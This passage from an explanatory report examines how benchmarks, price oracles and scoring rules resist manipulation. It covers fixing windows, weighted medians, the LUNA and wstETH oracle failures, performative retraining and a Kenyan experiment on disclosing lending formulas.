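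Weights in this model depend only on a trade's size, not its price, so the model doesn't show how best to combine size weights with a median or trimmed mean. Administrators combine them in practice. *Safeguarding Bitcoin benchmarks* (Chung, 2023) describes a bitcoin benchmark that divides an observation period into equal parts, takes the volume-weighted median of the trades in each, and averages the medians equally. If there were 12 parts, someone who moved one median by 1% would move the benchmark by about 0.08%. Chung, who runs the company that administers the benchmark, says the benchmark has been free of manipulation.

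### Longer windows

Manipulating a price for ten seconds has a small effect on a 60-second average, like the one Polymarket adopted, and none on a 60-second median if the price is otherwise steady. But manipulating it for 31 seconds moves the median all the way to the manipulated price. Both rules also delay real price changes. After a sudden jump, the average takes a minute to catch up, while the median stays still for half a minute and then jumps.

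The 4pm fix shows that a longer window can have drawbacks for users. Investment funds that want to exchange currency at the fix try to match it by trading while the administrator is collecting prices. In February 2015, after allegations that banks had rigged the fix, the administrator lengthened the collection window from one minute to five. In simulations by Evans and colleagues, the longer window halved the effect of a few false trades, but that effect was less than 0.01% with either window.

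The typical gap between the prices traders got and the fix rose from 0.012% to 0.071%. On an exchange of $100 million, that is a rise from about $12,000 to $71,000, though the gap can be in the trader's favour. A price that moves randomly will typically move about √5, or 2.2, times as far in five minutes as in one, which explains part of the rise. The difference between buying and selling prices also widened in most currencies. The comparison covers only three months on each side of the change, so other market conditions may have contributed.

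Traders can reduce the gap by spreading an order over the window. In the simulations, making five trades instead of one reduced it by about 60%. But the trading platform had a minimum trade of $1 million, so many smaller users could not split their orders.

The Full FX's *Want Change at the Fix?* (2022) reports that, despite the cost, most users who responded to the administrator thought a five-minute window was "about right". Some worried that a longer one would make the fix harder to match.

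*Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate* describes a study of one-, five- and 20-minute windows in which length mattered far more than how the benchmark weighted prices within the window. The choice between a median and a mean can still matter. Evans and colleagues found that dropping the top and bottom 5% of prices and averaging the rest was almost as robust as the median and came much closer to the average honest price.

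### Undisclosed sampling

The 4pm fix uses at most one trade per second from each trading platform, and its selection method is confidential. This prevents a manipulator from being sure that a particular false trade will count, but it also leaves honest users unsure which trades to match and requires everyone to trust the people who know the method.

Sampling one random moment is not necessarily safer than averaging. Suppose someone holds a price $6 too high for ten seconds of a 60-second window. The average rises by $1 for certain, while a single random reading has a one-in-six chance of being $6 too high. The expected error is $1 either way. A manipulator who needs an error of 50 cents would prefer the average, and one who needs $5 would prefer the random reading. Using the median of many random readings prevents both kinds of manipulation.

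### Limits on change per step

A system can also cap how far its estimate moves at each update. With a cap of 3%, a false tenfold rise takes 78 updates to pass through, which gives an operator time to notice. But a real fall of 90% takes 76 updates, and a lending program would overvalue the asset throughout.

Some systems discard unusual quotes instead. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) gives the example of ignoring a provider whose quote is more than 0.3% above the median of several providers. When a price really rises quickly, the first provider to report it can look faulty.

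### More sources and equal weights

Adding sources makes a benchmark harder to move only if the new sources are costly to move. Suppose an oracle takes the median price of three pools, one holding $8 million and two holding $1 million each. If each pool has equal weight, a manipulator can raise the median by 10% by moving the two small pools, which costs about $4,500. If the pools are weighted by their holdings, the manipulator has to move the large pool, which costs about $18,200.

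Müller and colleagues prove that these proportional weights are the best choice for a weighted median, whatever the size of the distortion. Hernando-Veciana reaches a similar conclusion for other costs, giving more weight to prices that are more expensive to manipulate. Such weights would have helped Nostra, whose oracle gave a new pool with very little money about as much weight as a sound source.

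Equal weights are safer, however, if the largest source breaks down. In the example, the large pool has 80% of the weight, so a software fault there would decide the price by itself. With equal weights, the two small pools would together outweigh it. A designer therefore has to judge whether a breakdown at the largest source is more likely than an attack on the small ones.

### Many feeds with one origin

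Several price feeds offer little protection if they copy the same source. Suppose a program takes the median of five feeds, and three of them get their prices from one exchange. Anyone who moves the price on that exchange controls three of the five readings and therefore the median. If the program counts those three feeds as one source, it has three independent prices, and a manipulator has to move two of them to control the median.

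Operators need to trace each feed to the place where people trade. Small disagreements between feeds can be reassuring, because feeds that always agree exactly, even when they are wrong, probably have a common origin. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports a surprising number of inconsistencies between websites that published stock and flight data.

Lending programs can also share a data source, so that one faulty feed harms several of them at once, as happened when the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022.

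### The LUNA price that stopped falling

Venus Protocol, a blockchain lending program, took its price for the LUNA token from the oracle company Chainlink. At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, that price reached a preset minimum of $0.107 and stopped updating. The market price kept falling, to about $0.01, but Venus continued to accept LUNA as collateral at $0.107.

Anyone could now buy LUNA and borrow against it at more than ten times its market value. According to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022), two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. At $0.01 each, those tokens were worth about $2.3 million. Venus noticed the discrepancy about four hours after the feed stopped and halted the whole program at about 15:15. In its first full count, Venus found a shortfall of about $14.2 million.

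The borrowers took advantage of an out-of-date estimate of a price that nobody had manipulated, and a slow average would have exposed Venus in the same way. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* reports that Blizz Finance, a lender on a different blockchain, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, after the same feed stopped.

Venus said it would add backup feeds and alerts for feeds that stop updating or differ too much from the market. If no backup was available, it would pause lending only in the affected token.

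### A cap that triggered forced sales

A limit can also make a price too low. The lending program Aave accepts wstETH, a token that represents ether its owner has locked up to earn rewards. As the rewards accumulate, each wstETH slowly becomes worth more ether. Aave caps how fast its estimate of this exchange rate can rise, so nobody can borrow against a suddenly inflated value.

On 10 March 2026, an automatic program tried to update the cap. It needed to raise a reference rate to about 1.2282, but a separate rule limited increases to 3% every three days. The program updated the rate's date as though the full increase had gone through. This left the cap at about 1.1939, while the market rate was about 1.228 (The Block, *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations*, 2026).

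The error lowered the rate that Aave used by only 2.85%, but that was enough to trigger sales of collateral from borrowers who were close to their limits. If a borrower owes 93% of the collateral's value and the program sells at 95%, an error of that size raises the apparent debt to 95.7%. Aave's program sold about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. Aave lost no money on the loans, and The Block reports that Aave planned to compensate the borrowers.

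Chaos Labs, which managed Aave's risk settings, blamed the configuration and said the design of the cap was sound. The *Post-Mortem* (2026) by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, argues that a simulation would have revealed the problem before the update took effect. Even a simple check that the new cap was above the current exchange rate would have been enough.

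## Training for strategic behaviour and deciding what to disclose

A designer can also use strategic classification, which means predicting how people will respond to a rule and choosing the rule that works best after they have responded. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Each person then sees the rule and can change x to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). Someone whom the rule would reject makes the change if being accepted is worth more to them than the lowest cost of changing to an x′ that the rule accepts. The designer wants decisions to match people's original features, so the best rule is the one that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

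Their example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates with success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, some parents would buy books just to raise it, and the school would soon be admitting their children.

### A one-threshold example

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and people whose true score is at least 60 will repay. Being accepted is worth $200 to an applicant, and raising a score by one point costs $20, so nobody raises it by more than 10 points. If the lender accepts scores of 60 and above, everyone with a true score over 50 gets a loan. If it raises the threshold to 70, only people with true scores over 60 get one.

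The table assumes 1,000 applicants with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Spent by unqualified people | Spent by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 65 | 50 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 70 | 0 | $0 | $10,000 |

Applicants spend the same total in each case. Raising the threshold makes the lender more accurate, but it moves the cost of manipulation onto people who would have repaid anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost qualified people must pay to be accepted the social burden. Here, averaged over the 400 qualified applicants, it rises from zero to $6.25 and then to $25.

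The higher threshold works perfectly only because everyone has the same costs. If half the applicants had to pay $40 a point, they could raise their scores by only five points. A threshold of 70 would then reject 25 qualified people who could not afford to reach it, and a threshold of 65 would accept 25 unqualified people who could afford to reach that score. Any threshold would result in at least 25 mistakes. Hidden differences like this are also why Frankel and Kartik recommend underusing manipulable data.

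With many features, the best rule can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for costs that depend on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always works. In their test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the fast method classified more accurately than a standard one, even when spammers manipulated only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

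### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Many operators don't try to predict the response. They wait for people to manipulate, retrain on the new data, and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this process settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Each round of retraining chooses

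θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average error on the data that θ_t produced.

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Suppose a road takes 15 minutes when an app forecasts 15. For every minute the forecast is above 15, some drivers avoid the road and the true time falls by k minutes. If the forecast is below 15, extra drivers take the road and the true time rises at the same rate. The app first forecasts 19, then uses each true time as its next forecast.

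| k | Successive forecasts, in minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19, 13, 16, 14.5, 15.3 | Settles at 15 |
| 1 | 19, 11, 19, 11, 19 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 19, 9, 24, 1.5, 35.3 | Swings more and more widely |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β.

In their notation, ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. In the road example γ equals β and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

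A lower recency weight helps the forecasts settle. If the app gives the last true time a weight of α and the old forecast the rest, each round multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 + k), so the forecasts settle when α is less than 2/(1 + k). With k = 1.5, the limit is 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 gives forecasts of 19, 14, 15.3 and 14.9. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining also settles more easily if some of the data don't react to the model. With k = 1.5, retraining would settle if slightly more than a third of the data didn't react.

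A stable model may not be the best one, because retraining fits the current data without accounting for how a different model would change them. In Frankel and Kartik's example, retraining settled on a weight of 0.68 when 0.59 was better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the stable and best models are close if the data respond only weakly to the model.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a case where retraining fails badly. In the simulation, the most informative of three features is also the easiest to fake, and half the people can fake features ten times as easily as the rest.

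| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Trained to expect manipulation | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies heavily on the easily faked feature, so people fake it. Retraining reduces the weight on that feature almost to zero, and people stop faking it. In the next round the feature is informative again, so retraining restores the weight. An operator who looked only at training error would prefer any of these rules to the last one, which performs far better in use.

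### The phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. It imitated lending apps already popular in Kenya, which use the same kind of data to decide whom to lend to. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what a rule inferred about them, such as their income.

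The researchers first needed to know how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use, so they could observe people's normal behaviour. In others, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit.

Suppose that changing a behaviour by d units costs cd²/2, and each unit earns a reward of r. The person gains rd − cd²/2, which is highest at

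d = r/c.

The cost of manipulation, c, can therefore be estimated from the size of the response. At the estimated costs, a reward of one cent per unit would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

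For each characteristic, the researchers trained two formulas that used at most three behaviours each. They fitted the ordinary formula to people's normal behaviour. For the strategy-robust formula, they used the cost estimates to predict how people would behave once they knew the formula, allowing for random differences in gaming ability, and fitted it to that predicted behaviour. The table shows the two formulas for income, in US cents per action.

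| Behaviour | Ordinary formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | +0.07 | Not used |
| Evening texts | Not used | −0.12 |

The robust formula relies much less on the number of texts sent, which is the easiest behaviour to change. It still uses that number, because even easily changed behaviour contains some information. In simulations, excluding the most manipulable behaviours sometimes made predictions worse.

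### When participants knew the formula

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some people saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn them. The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what the researchers wanted to pay them, across all the characteristics.

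| Situation | Ordinary formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust version's error was 11% lower (p = 0.02), but when it was hidden, the two versions had almost the same error. For income alone, the robust version's advantage under disclosure was small enough to be due to chance.

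Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues put the increase at only 9.3% for an operator who switches from the hidden ordinary formula to the disclosed robust one. Disclosing the robust formula, rather than keeping it hidden, raised its error by about 11%.

Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error would have occurred even without manipulation. Payments averaged less than $4 a week, and people might work harder to manipulate a rule that decided a large loan.

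An experiment like this is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, formulas trained on these guesses still did substantially better than the ordinary formula for income and very slightly worse for intelligence.

### Manipulation costs that depend on earlier decisions

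The rule itself can change even well-measured costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities instead.

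The model has two stages. In the first, the designer knows this year's manipulation costs and chooses a rule. That choice determines a range of possible costs for next year's applicants, and the designer prepares for the worst case in that range. In the second, the designer learns next year's actual costs and chooses a new rule.

In the lending example, if a coaching industry grew up around the lender's score and halved the cost of a point to $10, applicants could raise their scores by 20 points. The lender would have to raise its threshold to 80 to keep unqualified people out, and qualified people would spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. A lender that foresaw this might rely less on the score in the first year, even if that meant making a few more mistakes.

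In simulations, some based on college admissions data, the designer who considered later costs accepted worse results in the first stage in exchange for better ones in the second. Total losses fell, partly because the first rule changed later costs in a way that limited manipulation. Nobody has yet tested this on real applicants, and a designer would need years of data to estimate how a rule affects the price of coaching.

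### The case for hiding the rule

The Kenyan results support secrecy in the short run. Both formulas did better when hidden, and people who didn't know the formula were bad at guessing it. Across all the characteristics, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Björkegren and colleagues add that uncertainty about a rule can discourage risk-averse people from manipulating at all.

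The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that operators exaggerate the danger of disclosure, because few disclosures enable people to game a system. In the cost model, a disclosure helps with gaming only if it reveals a feature that people can change for less than they would gain, without improving the quality it measures. For example, telling borrowers that a long credit history counts doesn't help them game the system, because they can't quickly fake one.

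The experiment doesn't contradict this. Participants earned money for behaviour that was easy to change, and they had the exact weights and a calculator, which is close to the most useful disclosure for someone trying to game the system. A lender that only told applicants which kinds of information it used would reveal much less. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary explanation of a decision would do.

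Partial disclosure can improve decisions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that when designers reveal true but incomplete information about a rule, they can give qualified people enough to pass while leaving unqualified people with too little.

### What people believe about a hidden rule

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that a designer who hides a rule may not know what people think the rule is. The next table uses the earlier example of the lender with 1,000 applicants and a cost of $20 a point.

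| Actual threshold | Threshold that people expect | Mistakes | Spent by applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No idea, so nobody changes anything | None | $0 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 unqualified people accepted | $10,000 |
| 70 | 70 | None | $10,000 |
| 70 | 60 | 100 qualified people rejected | $10,000 |

Keeping the threshold secret is ideal if it stops people from trying to manipulate the system. But a threshold of 70 is set to account for manipulation, so it works only if qualified people know they have to reach it. A lender that raises its threshold and hides the change makes as many mistakes as one that ignores manipulation, but its mistakes harm people who would have repaid.

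In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study this problem when the rule keeps changing. People arrive one at a time and know the earlier rules but not the current one. Each person responds to an exponentially weighted average of the earlier rules. If the newest of these has a weight of α = 0.1, a new rule must stay in place for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of that average, and until then people respond mostly to rules that no longer apply.

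Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can greatly increase the designer's worst-case number of mistakes. The number rises by a factor of 1/α (ten in this example) in some settings and by a factor of k_in in others, where k_in is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical. A lender would face a high k_in if many kinds of applicant could produce the same perfect application.

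The result is only a limited argument against secrecy. It concerns the worst case and assumes that people always know the earlier rules, and that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it and responded to it. The factor of k_in can also appear when the rule is public, if people change their features even though the rule will still reject them.

Those assumptions also help explain why Shao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the Kenyan data. The researchers in Kenya never gave app users a hidden challenge after showing them a formula for the same characteristic, so hiding the formula left users guessing. In Shao and colleagues' model, people confidently act on out-of-date information when the rule is hidden. An operator that has just launched a system is closer to the experiment, while one that has published its cutoffs for years is closer to the model.

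### Learning a hidden rule from its outputs

A system with a live feed gives people many chances to work out its rule. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, even if nobody leaks it. A person who can submit test applications to the lender can find a threshold between 0 and 100 to within a point in seven tests, by halving the range each time. A formula like those in Kenya has three weights and a constant. If payments always matched the formula exactly, someone who changed one behaviour at a time could calculate all four numbers from four payments.

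Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data for a digital lender, spent several months studying which loans it approved, and then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers who sent fake cars past the same point on Waze also inferred its averaging formula just by watching the speed it displayed.

Frequent retraining makes manipulators' knowledge of a model go out of date. The fraudster's months of study would have been of little use if the lender had changed its formula substantially every week. But a retrained model often resembles the last one, and frequent changes also keep honest people from learning what the system requires of them. Changing a rule only to confuse manipulators can therefore leave people with the outdated beliefs that Shao and colleagues warn about.

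Random sampling times for a benchmark avoid this problem, because the operator can publish the method and hide only each day's draw.

Some operators have to disclose how their systems make decisions, at least in part. People won't bet on a contract unless they know how it settles, and anyone can usually inspect the code of a lending program on a blockchain. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. These systems need rules that still work when people know them. Where secrecy is possible, training a rule to withstand disclosure is still a sensible precaution. In Kenya, the robust formula did no worse than the ordinary one while both were hidden, and when people learned the formulas, its error rose about half as much as the ordinary one's.
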